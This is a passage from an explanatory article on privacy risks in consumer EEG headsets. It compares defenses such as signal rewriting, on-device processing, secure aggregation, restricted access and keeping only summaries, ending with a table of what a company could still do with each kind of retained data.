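If the noise is as strong as the signal, the correlation between the true and estimated spectrum falls only to 0.71. An estimate this rough may not distinguish two people with similar brains, but it may still show that someone's rhythms are unusually slow. Tai did not test whether the estimated spectra revealed any diagnosis.

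A defense that removed every lasting difference between people would also remove lasting signs of age and illness. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method partly does this. In one measure of signal strength, it kept 14% to 21% of the differences between people and 44% to 56% of the differences between imagined movements. It might therefore weaken a permanent sign of illness. A seizure would be more likely to remain in the signal, because it is a sudden change within a recording, more like an imagined movement.

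But a company can leave some of these differences in the signal and still stop someone from finding a name. If 1% of 500,000 users have epilepsy, a recording that clearly shows epilepsy could belong to any of 5,000 people.

Designers can try to hide particular traits as well as identity. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a method that made it difficult for software to recover people's identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces. Designers have to decide in advance what to hide, and they usually need training data labeled with it. The method therefore can't reliably hide signs of a disease that researchers only learn to detect ten years from now. A company that wants to train a medical model also has to keep the signs of illness that its customers may want to hide.

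The same review describes generating artificial EEG to share in place of real recordings. That avoids publishing anyone's actual signal, but the generator still has to learn from real recordings and could memorize some of them.

### What consumer companies do

There appears to be no public evidence that any consumer EEG company alters its recordings in these ways. Bradbury reports that Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training, and Emotiv says it replaces names with codes. A company that did more would have had an obvious reason to say so when reporters asked about privacy.

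Marcello Ienca, who criticized the security of consumer brain-computer interfaces in a 2018 study, told Scientific American that he believed most of these devices still lacked state-of-the-art privacy technologies.

### Simpler measures

A company can reduce the risk without altering the signal by collecting less of it or keeping it in fewer places.

**Processing on the device** is the most effective option if the recording never leaves it. The headband or phone works out the sleep stages, sends only those to the company and deletes the raw signal. The company then has no archive of raw recordings to search, sell or lose in a breach. The drawback for customers is that a better sleep-staging program can't reanalyze their past nights.

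The company can still train a model by collecting only the weight changes that each phone computes. Secure aggregation reduces the risk that those changes leak information. In a simplified version, Ana's phone adds a secret random number to its update and Ben's phone subtracts the same number from its own. The server receives two meaningless values, but their sum is correct. Sadiq and Toorani cite a 2026 project that implemented this approach for hospital EEG, including a way to recover if a participant drops out.

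**Restricted access** keeps the full recordings on the company's servers and lets approved researchers analyze them there. It preserves all of the data's usefulness, and the company can withdraw someone's access later. It doesn't protect people from the company itself, or from a buyer that takes over its servers.

**Keeping only summaries** can help a lot or very little, depending on the summary. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's simplest attack used only the signal strength at each electrode between 8 and 30 Hz. Before any defense was applied, it identified the right person on another day in 84.3% of trials among nine people and 69.0% among 54. Those recordings came from about 20 laboratory electrodes, so the attack would probably be less accurate with a four-electrode headband. Still, a company that deletes the waveform but keeps the band strengths may have kept much of the information that identifies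 its customers.

The table compares what a company could still do in each case. The answers are judgments based on the studies so far, because nobody has directly compared these options on a consumer headset.

| What the company keeps | Could it match customers by their brain signal? | Could it look for new signs of illness later? | Could it train a brain foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings without names | Yes, with errors | Yes | Yes |
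| Raw recordings with restricted access | Yes, with errors | Yes | Yes |
| Rewritten recordings only | Probably, if it trained a new identifier | Probably for some illnesses | Yes, perhaps a worse one |
| Strength of each frequency band | Probably, less accurately | For some illnesses | Only a limited one |
| Sleep stages only | Hardly | Only from sleep patterns | No |

Even sleep stages would reveal a customer's bedtimes if they were stored with exact times. Storing minutes since the start of the recording instead would remove the clock times and still let the app show how long the customer slept.
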